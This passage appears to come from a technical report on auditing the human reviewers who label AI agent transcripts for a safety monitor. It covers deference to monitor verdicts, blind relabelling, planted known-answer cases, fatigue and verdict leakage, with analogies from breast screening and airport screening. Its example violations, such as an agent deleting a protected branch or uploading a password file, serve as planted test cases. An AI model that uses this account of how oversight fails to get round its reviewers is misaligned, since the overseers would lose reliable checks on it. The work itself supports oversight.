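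The adjudicator needs to be blind too. If the adjudicator saw the monitor's verdicts and copied half of them, about 34 of the rejected false alarms would return and the measured precision would be 49%. In the Scottish breast screening service studied in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), the arbiter sees both earlier opinions. Even with the labels hidden, an adjudicator who receives only disputed cases knows that somebody saw a violation. Mixing in cases on which the reviewers agreed removes this clue and gives an estimate of how often both reviewers were wrong.

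*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether model judges notice when a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Its three annotators work separately and must quote the words that overstate the evidence. If reviewers of AI transcripts also had to quote the offending command, they couldn't cite one that isn't in the transcript, and an auditor could later see what a disagreement was about.

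Some disagreements have nothing to do with the verdict. Survey coders who reclassify the same answers weeks later sometimes change more than 10% of their codes. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their standards as they grade, partly in response to the cases they see. A developer who relabels January's cases in June may be measuring a change in the reviewers' idea of a violation. Relabelling some cases whose first reviewer never saw a verdict would show how much disagreement to expect when reviewers can't copy the verdict.

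### Dependent and independent verification

Statistical agencies faced this problem long before AI monitors existed. Census clerks turn written answers, such as a person's occupation, into numerical codes, and other clerks check their work. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) distinguishes two ways of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer without seeing the first code.

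Lyberg reports a test of dependent verification in the 1965 Swedish census. Three skilled coders separately recoded a sample, and their majority answer served as the truth. In one part of the sample, dependent verification had reduced errors from 19 to 9 on a simple question about a person's relationship to the head of the household. On the harder task of coding a person's industry, it had removed only a third of the errors, reducing them from 80 to 53. Lyberg notes that these figures probably understate its effectiveness, because some of the supposed errors matched one of the three skilled coders' answers.

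Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report later experiments in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*. Dependent checkers missed at least half of coding errors, and people who checked a list of housing units against what they found on the ground added only 81% of the missing ones. Beck and colleagues based their experiment with emissions tables on this work. They also took from it one explanation, which they did not test, that people expect a suggestion to follow some logic and so hesitate to treat it as a random mistake.

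By 1986 Statistics Sweden had mostly switched to independent verification. In its 1970 census, two coders worked separately and a third coded the item only if they disagreed, which saved money. Independent verification still costs more, takes longer and produces some errors. In one series of tests, an expert judged the majority code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. That rate is good for coding occupations, but violations occur in only 2% of the example transcripts, so a similar rate of false alarms could nearly double the number of recorded violations. Two coders who both overlook an instruction can also outvote a careful colleague, which is a reason to prefer a skilled adjudicator to a majority vote.

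### How randomised display measures deference

In randomised display, the software randomly shows or hides the verdict each time a case enters the queue. When it hides the verdict, it also hides the score, the explanation and any highlighting. The reviewer labels the case as usual, and the software records the label and whether the verdict was visible. If the reviewer also has to decide how to respond to an incident, the software can reveal the verdict once the label is final.

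Because the assignment is random, the two groups of cases are alike on average, and a difference between their labels beyond what chance would produce must come from the display. A copied verdict on a flagged case is always "violation", so with a deference rate of *d*:

shown = *d* + (1 − *d*) × hidden

*d* = (shown − hidden) / (1 − hidden)

"Shown" is the share of flagged cases that reviewers label as violations when they can see the verdict, and "hidden" is the share when they can't. In the running example these are 63% and 26.5%, so *d* is (0.63 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.5.

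On passed cases, copying removes "violation" labels, and the formula becomes *d* = (hidden − shown) / hidden. The developer should estimate *d* separately for flagged and passed cases, since the rates may differ. Each estimate measures copying minus any rejection of the monitor's verdicts out of distrust, so a negative *d* means that distrust is stronger.

### How many cases the test needs

A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. A test that meets it detects a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five, and reports an effect that doesn't exist one time in twenty. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

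*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*h*(1 − *h*) + *s*(1 − *s*))]² / (*s* − *h*)²

Here *h* is the hidden share, *s* is the shown share and *m* is their average.

| Cases | Deference rate | Hidden share | Shown share | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.5 | 26.5% | 63% | 28 |
| Flagged | 0.1 | 26.5% | 34% | 610 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 3,100 |

Detecting strong deference on flagged cases therefore takes only 56 cases (28 per group), an eighth of the flags in the example. But the resulting estimate of *d* would be very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.71. Estimating *d* to within 0.1 either way would take about 200 cases per group. Detecting a rate of 0.1 would require all the flags from about 28,000 transcripts.

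Passed cases need far more labels because reviewers rarely call them violations, with or without the verdict. To need fewer, the developer could test only transcripts that scored just below the threshold, where violations are more common. In the example, about 1,100 transcripts per group would be enough if they scored between 0.4 and 0.6, but the result might not apply to transcripts with very low scores. Another option is to plant wrong verdicts on cases with known answers.

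These figures assume that the labels are independent. If the software hid the verdict from some reviewers and showed it to others, differences between reviewers would add noise and the developer would need more cases. Hiding the verdict on a random share of every reviewer's cases avoids most of this problem, because each reviewer labels some cases with the verdict and some without it.

### Estimates from breast screening and bail hearings

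In English breast screening, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. This allows a large but non-randomised comparison. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed 1.1 million women's results in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. The formula gives a *d* of about 0.16. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so 2.32% of the time if the decision was visible and 2.33% if it was hidden, so there was no sign of copying.

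Even this modest copying matters, because English centres send disagreements to arbitration. When a second reader copies a mistaken recall, the two readers agree and nobody else may check it. In the centres that hid the first reader's decision, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% in the others. But first readers at those centres also recalled slightly fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to see in either group. Part of the difference in cancer rates may therefore come from the centres' staff or patients.

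In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. When the algorithm advised cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the advice and in 52% after seeing it. That gives a *d* of about 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.26. When the algorithm advised release without payment, the estimate of *d* is 0.23, but the data are also compatible with no influence.

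All these rates are well below the 0.3 to 0.7 implied by the small radiology experiments. Those experiments measured deference only when the advice was wrong, while the second readers in England were responding to a colleague, whose decision they may treat differently from a machine's. A developer can't infer *d* for its own reviewers from either setting, which is a good reason to measure it.

### What a difference proves

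A difference between the two groups proves that the verdict influenced the labels, but not that it made them worse. In the bail experiment, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its advice, yet the share of wrong decisions did not change. A reviewer who sees a verdict may also reread the transcript and find a real violation. The formula counts this as deference, even though the reviewer judged the evidence.

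Whether copying helps depends on how good the monitor is. If the developer hides the verdict on half of the 434 flags, each group has 217 cases, including about 70 violations.

| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Violations labelled correctly | 56 | 63 |
| Harmless cases labelled as violations | 1 | 74 |

Seeing the verdict helps the reviewer catch seven more violations but adds 73 false alarms, so the labels get much worse. If 90% of the monitor's flags were correct, the same reviewer with the same deference rate would make about 30 mistakes in 217 cases with the verdict and 39 without it. Showing the verdict would then improve the labels, but a later decline in the monitor's precision would take longer to show up in them.

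The developer needs the true answers for some cases, but not all, to tell these situations apart. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released without it. They show that randomisation still makes it possible to compare error rates with and without the advice. The same reasoning works for flags. An expert could check only the cases labelled "violation" in each group. Both groups contain about the same number of real violations, so if the expert confirms seven more in the shown group, reviewers in the hidden group must have missed about seven more.

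### How the verdict leaks

Reviewers can often infer a hidden verdict from other information. The simplest clue is a queue that contains only flagged cases. Suppose this clue alone makes reviewers label 30% of cases "violation" without judging them, and seeing the verdict raises that share to 50%. The formula would then give a *d* of 0.29 instead of 0.5. An estimate near zero may therefore mean either that reviewers judge independently or that they could infer the verdict even when it was hidden.

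Mixing passed cases into the queue removes this clue, but it also makes violations rarer. With equal numbers of flagged and passed cases, the share of violations would fall from 32% to 16%, and reviewers might become stricter about what counts as a violation. The developer should use the same mix whether the verdict is shown or hidden.

Other clues to the verdict are easier to overlook. A queue sorted by score puts the most suspicious cases first, and a severity tag shows that something flagged the case. Highlighted passages show where the monitor found the problem. Urgent requests, like those OpenAI's reviewers receive for severe cases, could reveal the verdict. Where a model summarises flags for reviewers, as at Anthropic, the summary is likely to contain the monitor's argument.

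Reviewers may also look up the hidden verdict. The English screening software replaces a hidden opinion with the word "Entered", but Cooper and colleagues note that a second reader could still find it in the paper notes. They think this was rare because readers were busy. In the Scottish service, second readers start without the first opinion and can choose to view it. De Vries and colleagues could not tell who had done so, but second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than them. The software should therefore also hide the names of earlier reviewers and log every time a reviewer opens the verdict.

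Potato's *Judge Calibration*, a tool for comparing model judges with human labels, prevents the most direct leak by keeping the models' answers in a separate store and never loading them into the labelling page. A developer can look for remaining clues by asking reviewers to guess the verdict from the queue screen before they open the transcript. If they guess better than chance, something on the screen is revealing the verdict.

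### Why relabelling can miss fatigue

Hiding the verdict does nothing about fatigue. The tired reviewer in the threshold example labels 19.5% of flagged transcripts as violations, while a rested reviewer labels 26.5%. An equally tired second reviewer would also label 19.5% as violations. The adjudicator would recover violations that only one of them missed, but would never see those that both missed. Tired reviewers probably overlook many of the same subtle cases.

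Having rested reviewers relabel the cases would show the gap, but not its cause. Randomising each case's position in the session would isolate the effect of time on task. Detecting a drop from 26.5% to 19.5% would take about 570 early and 570 late cases. Also randomising whether the verdict is shown would reveal whether reviewers defer to it more as the session goes on, but would take many more cases.

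Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a trial with 1.2 million women that randomised whether the second reader examined each batch of mammograms in the same order as the first reader or in reverse. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, reversing the order should help, because each reader would be fresh for the cases the other saw last. Reversing the order made no difference, as readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and they disagreed about equally often.

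Individual readers' average recall rate did fall, however, from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed the same readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Recall rates fell whichever end of the batch the readers started from, so the women's characteristics could not explain the decline. The readers also got faster, but they found the same share of cancers throughout, including those diagnosed within three years of screening, and raised fewer false alarms.

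This is strong evidence that long sessions don't always make expert reviewers miss more. It fits the laboratory finding that people become stricter over time about what they flag, since these readers seem to have stopped recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer. But the readers in England examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, audit their missed cancers, and set their own pace and breaks. A team labelling AI transcripts with a fixed quota and little feedback could miss more real violations as it becomes stricter. As with deference, an effect of position shows that the labels changed, but the developer needs transcripts with known answers to find out whether they got worse.

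### Blind checks of model judges

Some researchers already use blind labels to evaluate model judges. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a judge on 50 outputs it had passed and 50 it had failed. Two authors labelled the outputs without seeing the judge's verdict, score or reasoning, or which model had produced each one. Their labels matched the judge's verdicts on 91 of the 100, and they agreed with each other on 20 of the 22 both had labelled. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had two people separately label each of 90 possible rule violations by chatbots, and they agreed with its judge 87% of the time.

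These results suggest that good judges can agree with people who haven't seen their answers, but the level of agreement depends on which cases are chosen. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models treat countries even-handedly, asked two people to score 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 between the main judge and the annotators, and 0.75 between the two annotators. But half of the pairs had been chosen for maximal disagreement. On the randomly chosen half, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81. A developer who adds difficult transcripts to a blind sample should report the random part separately.

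The effect of hiding information is easier to test when the reviewer is a model, because a model can judge the same case twice without remembering its first answer. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour, had its judges score 3,600 responses again with the responding model's reasoning hidden. They gave the same label 94% of the time, and the study's main result barely changed. Some of the other 6% of labels might have changed even with the reasoning visible, since models don't always repeat their answers.

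*Poli-Bias* checked its main judge's ordinary variation by running it again with nothing hidden. Agreement with the original scores was 0.99 for the repeat run and 0.97 for a run with the countries' names masked, where 1 means identical scores. The names therefore had little effect beyond the judge's ordinary variation. A developer who hides a monitor's verdict from a model reviewer needs the same kind of repeat run, or they could mistake random changes in the labels for deference.

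## Inserting cases with known answers

A developer can measure how often reviewers are wrong by mixing cases whose correct labels it already knows into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which they are. Randomising whether reviewers see the automated verdict shows whether it changes their labels, while these known-answer cases also show which labels are wrong. The method is now routine in airport security but predates it. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 described it as a common suggestion for people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods.

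### How to plant a case

The developer first establishes the correct label for each case. One way to create a known violation is to take a real session in which an agent deleted only the branches the user had named, then edit the record so that the agent also deletes a branch the user had told it to keep. Someone outside the labelling team should check that the original session contained no other violation and that the new deletion clearly breaks the policy. Harmless cases take more work, because someone has to read the whole session to confirm that it contains no violations.

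The next step is to disguise the case. File names, times and user details have to fit the rest of the queue, and the deleted branch must be missing from any later listing. The review software then places the case at a random point in a reviewer's queue and records the reviewer's label, the displayed verdict and the case's position in the session.

Finally, the software keeps the case out of the calibration set, the incident counts and any training data. Suppose a developer left 100 planted violations among the 10,000 transcripts in the example, and the monitor flagged 95 of them. Even with perfect labels, the monitor's measured sensitivity would be 78% instead of 70%.

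Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, followed a similar procedure in a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They gave the patients fictitious names and dates of birth. Radiologists did not learn that a case was planted until they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

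The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12%. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases showed cancer. An announced test full of violations could likewise make a labelling team look much better at catching violations than it is in its normal work.

### Threat image projection in airports

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds X-ray images of weapons to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the original image, since the bag could still contain a real weapon. A developer who edits a live transcript to create a test case would also need someone to review the original.

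*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this data. It covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

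However, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. Scores on planted cases are therefore more useful for comparing reviewers, or the same team at different times, than for estimating how many real violations reviewers catch.

Planted images can also reveal fatigue. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect less after ten minutes. The first drop was 2%, but the rate fell faster as the shift went on.

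At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of planted images rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. On average a screener saw 345 planted images every six months, or about 2,800 over the whole period. The airport drew them from two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth every year, so long-serving screeners must have seen some images more than once.

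Some planted images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a large European airport. About one in six images showed the weapon at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate on planted images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

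The software's placement of the weapons had a larger effect. It often projected them onto simple images, such as a few loose items in a tray, and the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers excluded those images. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag. A labelling team would make the same mistake if it planted violations mostly in short, tidy transcripts.

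### Gold questions in crowdsourced labelling

People who hire online workers to label data use cases with known answers, called gold questions, mainly to find careless workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A reviewer who labels 10,000 transcripts would need 100. But if those 100 resembled ordinary traffic, only two would be violations, so a developer has to choose the proportion of violations deliberately.

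Gold questions work less well if they are easy. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did much better than poor ones on hard tasks but about the same on easy ones. Easy questions would catch a reviewer who clicks at random, but perhaps not one who skims. Still, their answers are less open to dispute, which is a good reason to prefer them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way of selecting questions whose answers are highly certain.

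Workers also learn to recognise the known-answer questions. When the pool is small, questions repeat and workers flag them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* adds that annotators can collude, and members of a labelling team could warn each other in a group chat. The developer should therefore use each case only a few times and retire it once reviewers start discussing it.

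*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) provides a checklist of details for researchers to report, including how they selected gold questions, how often these appeared and what score they required. Readers would need the same details to interpret a monitor developer's claim that its reviewers passed such a test.

### Four kinds of planted case

A planted case can be a violation or harmless, and the verdict shown with it can be right or wrong. The table shows the expected results for the reviewer in the running example, who labels 80% of violations and 99% of harmless cases correctly when working alone, but copies half the verdicts.

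| Correct label | Displayed verdict | Share labelled correctly | What the errors reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | "Violation" (right) | 90% | Fatigue, if errors increase during a session |
| Violation | "No violation" (wrong) | 40% | Omission errors |
| Harmless | "No violation" (right) | 99.5% | The reviewer's own false alarms |
| Harmless | "Violation" (wrong) | 49.5% | Commission errors |

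Some of the errors on violations with a wrong verdict are not the monitor's fault, because this reviewer would miss 20% of violations anyway. Comparing right and wrong verdicts on the same kind of case separates the causes:

*d* = share correct with a right verdict − share correct with a wrong verdict

The difference is 90% − 40% for violations and 99.5% − 49.5% for harmless cases, so both give the true deference rate of 0.5. Dividing 40% by 1 − *d* gives 80%, the share of violations the reviewer would catch alone. The software must assign the verdicts at random, because otherwise the cases with wrong verdicts might be harder.

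If the reviewer trusts the monitor's passes more than its flags, the two differences will not match. The difference for violations mostly measures how often the reviewer copies a "no violation" verdict, and the difference for harmless cases almost entirely measures how often they copy a "violation" verdict.

This method needs far fewer cases than randomising the display of verdicts on transcripts the monitor passed. Detecting a deference rate *d* of 0.5 takes about 13 planted violations shown with a correct verdict and 13 with a wrong one, compared with about 3,100 ordinary transcripts in each group. Fifty planted violations in each group would put *d* between roughly 0.34 and 0.66.

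Planted violations that the monitor flags correctly measure fatigue, because a reviewer who misses one cannot have copied the verdict. Distrust of the monitor could also cause misses, but it would look like fatigue only if it grew during the session. Copying hides part of the decline, however. If a reviewer copies the verdict half the time, a fall in unaided detection from 80% to 60% lowers the share labelled correctly only from 90% to 80%. Detecting that smaller drop takes about 200 planted violations early in the session and 200 late in it, compared with about 80 in each period if the software hides the verdict. A team that mainly wants to measure fatigue should therefore hide the verdict.

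### How many cases to plant

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted violations, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 67% to 89%. With 200 planted violations and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. Both intervals assume the cases are independent. Fifty versions of one violation, such as a deleted branch, would provide much less information than fifty different violations.

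Measuring a decline takes more cases. By the sample-size formula for randomised display, a developer would need about 105 planted violations in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. At one planted violation per 100 cases, that would require about 21,000 cases in total. Ten reviewers each labelling 50 transcripts a day would need about two months to get through them.

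Ranking individual reviewers is harder still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that it followed a standard formula, in which a test with reliability *r* that becomes *k* times as long has a new reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier periods, which is enough for a first indication. The calculated reliability would be 0.54 with 50 images and 0.82 with 200. As the images became easier for the screeners, their scores bunched near the top, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach 0.7.

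False alarms are the hardest to measure precisely. In the running example, a reviewer can mislabel at most about one harmless transcript in 760. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer stays within that limit, the developer would need the reviewer to label about 2,280 planted harmless cases without a mistake. Having an expert recheck every ordinary case that the reviewer labels a violation would be more practical.

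Preparing the cases also takes time. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has planted mock cases in its workload since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports a target of 5% of each section's caseload and estimates that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

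### Planted violations make violations less rare

People detect a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so planting violations can raise the detection rate that the planted cases are meant to measure. Adding one planted violation per 100 cases to traffic with a 2% violation rate raises the violation rate to about 3%. Among transcripts that the monitor passed, the same addition would raise it from 0.6% to 1.6%.

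Such small additions probably have a modest effect. If the miss rate falls linearly with the logarithm of prevalence, at the rate implied by the 2005 search experiment, raising prevalence from 2% to 3% would reduce misses by about two percentage points, and raising it from 0.6% to 1.6% would reduce them by five or six. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence, by 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. That also implies a small effect, but their data covered only differences of 25 to 48 points, so the estimate may not hold for a difference of one.

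In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), students and other young adults searched for targets that appeared in 4% of images. When extra images with targets raised the share to 44%, people took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target, up from 13.5. They found more of the targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. False alarms are especially damaging in a calibration set, so planting violations at a high rate to keep reviewers alert could make the labels worse.

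The benefit may also be limited to the kind of target planted. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which showing people tools often helped them find a rare tool, but showing them water bottles often did not help them find a rare gun. Planting many obvious permission errors might therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a disguised command.

A developer can avoid most of the bias by planting cases continuously at a low rate. Reviewers then label real violations under the same conditions as planted ones, so the measured detection rate applies to both. The bias arises when a developer plants cases for a month and applies the result to labels from earlier months. Randomly varying the planting rate from week to week would show how much it affects detection.

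Continuous planting also risks leading reviewers to assume that every violation is a test. If a team plants one violation per 100 transcripts that the monitor passed, about 60% of the violations in those transcripts would be planted. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted item. A labelling team can reduce this risk by giving feedback weeks later, in summary form, so that reviewers have to treat each case as real.

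### Planted cases are easier to recognise

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts in Houston recognised 51 of 901 completed mock cases, or 5.7%. In the section that tests seized drugs, analysts recognised 11%. Clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive file numbers, and the quality team's appearance in the record of who had handled the evidence. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

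The laboratory gives analysts a gift card when they identify a mock case and explain how, and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Their explanations show the quality team what to fix, but the scheme also makes analysts look for mock cases. The 5.7% leaves out cases that analysts recognised but didn't report. If reviewers recognised 15% of planted violations, always labelled those correctly and caught 60% of the rest, their measured detection rate would be 66%.

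AI transcripts contain plenty of similar clues. A session that a model wrote from scratch may have an unnaturally tidy user or a project with no history, which is a reason to edit real sessions instead. Reviewers might also contact the engineer named on the session. Houston's quality team tells the police officer named on each mock request about it, so that the officer doesn't give the test away. Before using a set of planted cases, a developer could ask a few people outside the team to pick them out from real ones. If they do better than chance, the planted cases are still too easy to recognize and need more work.

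Planted cases may also be easier because a developer who chooses only violations that several experts agree on will mostly choose obvious ones. The developer can avoid this by constructing the violation, since they then know that a disguised command uploads a password file even if no expert would notice it. Constructing violations doesn't help with disputes about consent, because editing a transcript can't settle what the policy allows. A developer would therefore learn little from even a good set of planted cases about the kind of dispute behind most of auto mode's misses.

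Houston's firearms section plants deliberately difficult cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes cases built with guns that leave poor marks on bullets, or with two guns of the same type. Examiners never wrongly matched or excluded a gun, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of comparisons that had a definite answer, and in 74% of those where the bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns. The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers if they are technically sound. If a monitor's reviewers can answer "unclear", the developer should report how often they do, because a reviewer who gave that answer in every hard case would otherwise seem to make no mistakes.

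### Reference answers can be wrong

In Houston, every unexpected result turned out to come from a mistake in preparing the case. One analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and the quality team found that it had contaminated the sample while preparing it. In the firearms section, the correct answers to 12 comparisons were lost because someone had forgotten to mark the bullets in invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off.

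Taking reference answers from old labels would be a worse mistake. Suppose the developer took the 346 transcripts labeled "violation" by the reviewer who copies half the verdicts and planted them as known violations. A perfect reviewer would agree with only 43% of these reference answers, while a reviewer who copied every verdict would agree with 79%, so the deference the test was meant to detect would earn a higher score.

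*How Many Workers to Ask?* proposes building large gold sets automatically from the combined answers of several workers. Combining answers reduces random mistakes, but it would keep errors the workers share, including any they all copied from the same monitor. Constructed violations and cases that experts labelled without seeing a monitor's verdict are safer sources. When several reviewers who do well on other planted cases all reject the same reference answer, the developer should recheck the answer before counting their labels as errors.

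### Deliberately showing false verdicts

To measure omission and commission errors, the software has to show reviewers verdicts that the developer knows are wrong. Reviewers who find out may feel tricked and start to reject correct verdicts too.

How much the planted false verdicts affect reviewers' trust in the monitor depends on whether they are flags or passes. Only 32% of the monitor's 434 flags are correct, and adding 20 false ones would lower that apparent precision only to 31%. Its passes are right 99.4% of the time, so planting one miss per 100 passes would make them seem wrong more than twice as often, and reviewers might read passed transcripts more suspiciously. The measured deference rate would then understate how often reviewers deferred when labeling before the test.

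If blind relabelling has uncovered violations that the monitor missed, the developer can insert those cases with the verdict the monitor actually gave, which avoids deceiving reviewers about that verdict. These cases are realistic but probably harder than average, so the developer should compare reviewers' accuracy on them with accuracy on the same cases when the verdict is hidden.

The developer should tell reviewers in advance that the queue contains test cases and that some of the displayed verdicts will be wrong, without saying which ones. All 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case. Airport screeners also know that planted images measure their performance. Telling reviewers may make them somewhat more careful, but if they are told all year round, this affects real and planted cases alike.

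False verdicts should never appear on real cases, because a reviewer who believed one might let a harmful action continue. Planted cases need a safeguard too, because a reviewer who finds a violation in one might suspend an agent or report an engineer. The review software should intercept any such action before it takes effect, as the hospital study did with abnormal reports.

Punishing individual reviewers for low scores is risky, partly because the scores are imprecise. Suppose a developer requires reviewers to catch at least 75% of planted violations. A reviewer who catches 80% in the long run would fail about one time in five on a test of 20 cases, and almost one time in ten on a test of 100. Penalties would also give reviewers a stronger reason to share planted cases with each other. Errors caused by a false verdict deserve particular care, since the developer set out to cause them.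 In airport security, the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

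## Changing the review process and recovering usable labels

Planted cases and hidden verdicts show a developer how often reviewers go wrong. To get better labels, the developer has to either change the review process or correct the labels afterwards. None of the experiments behind the remedies below used people who label agents' transcripts for a monitor, though a few came close.

| Remedy | Main target | Where researchers have tested it |
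|---|---|---|
| Judging before the verdict appears | Deference | Mock criminal cases |
| Prompts that require reasoning | Deference | Food choices, AI writing plans |
| Breaks and shorter sessions | Fatigue | Laboratory watches |
| Caps on daily cases | Fatigue | A simulation of reviewing agents' actions |
| Rotation between tasks | Fatigue | Proposed for overseeing agents, but not tested there |
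| Feedback on errors | Fatigue, perhaps deference | Laboratory watches, visual search, checking translations |
| Two independent readers | Individual mistakes, and deference if neither sees the verdict | Breast screening, census coding |

### Judging before the verdict appears

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from written witness statements. Each person judged three cases and saw an assessment of each, supposedly from an AI. The assessment of the last case was wrong. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

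The advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment. When they could then confirm or change the AI's answer, 43% of those who had judged first ended up with the right one, which was not reliably better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment from the start. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three misleading cases right at this step.

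Of the 76 people who saw the AI's wrong assessment first, only 15 agreed with it. Another 26 gave the right answer, so the remaining 35 must have chosen the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Reviewers who can answer "unclear" might also choose it when a verdict contradicts what they have read.

For a calibration set, the software should therefore lock the first answer and use it as the label, even if the reviewer later changes their mind. These labels may be less accurate when the AI is right. In such cases, people in the first experiment who judged alone made more mistakes than those who had seen the AI's assessment, although the second experiment found no such difference. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

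Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict may also be too slow for urgent incidents. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, cites evidence that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the AI's recommendation first.

### Prompts that make reviewers reason

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice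 and an explanation immediately.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed its choice of ingredient | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing functions closed a little under half of the gap between people with immediate advice and people with none. The three designs did not differ reliably. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. People also found the forcing designs more complex, so a team that chose review software by satisfaction scores might reject them.

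A later test is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Asking people to identify a plan's hidden assumptions led to less over-reliance than asking what would happen if a step changed. But neither prompt produced results reliably different from those with no prompt, and in one adjusted analysis the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback.

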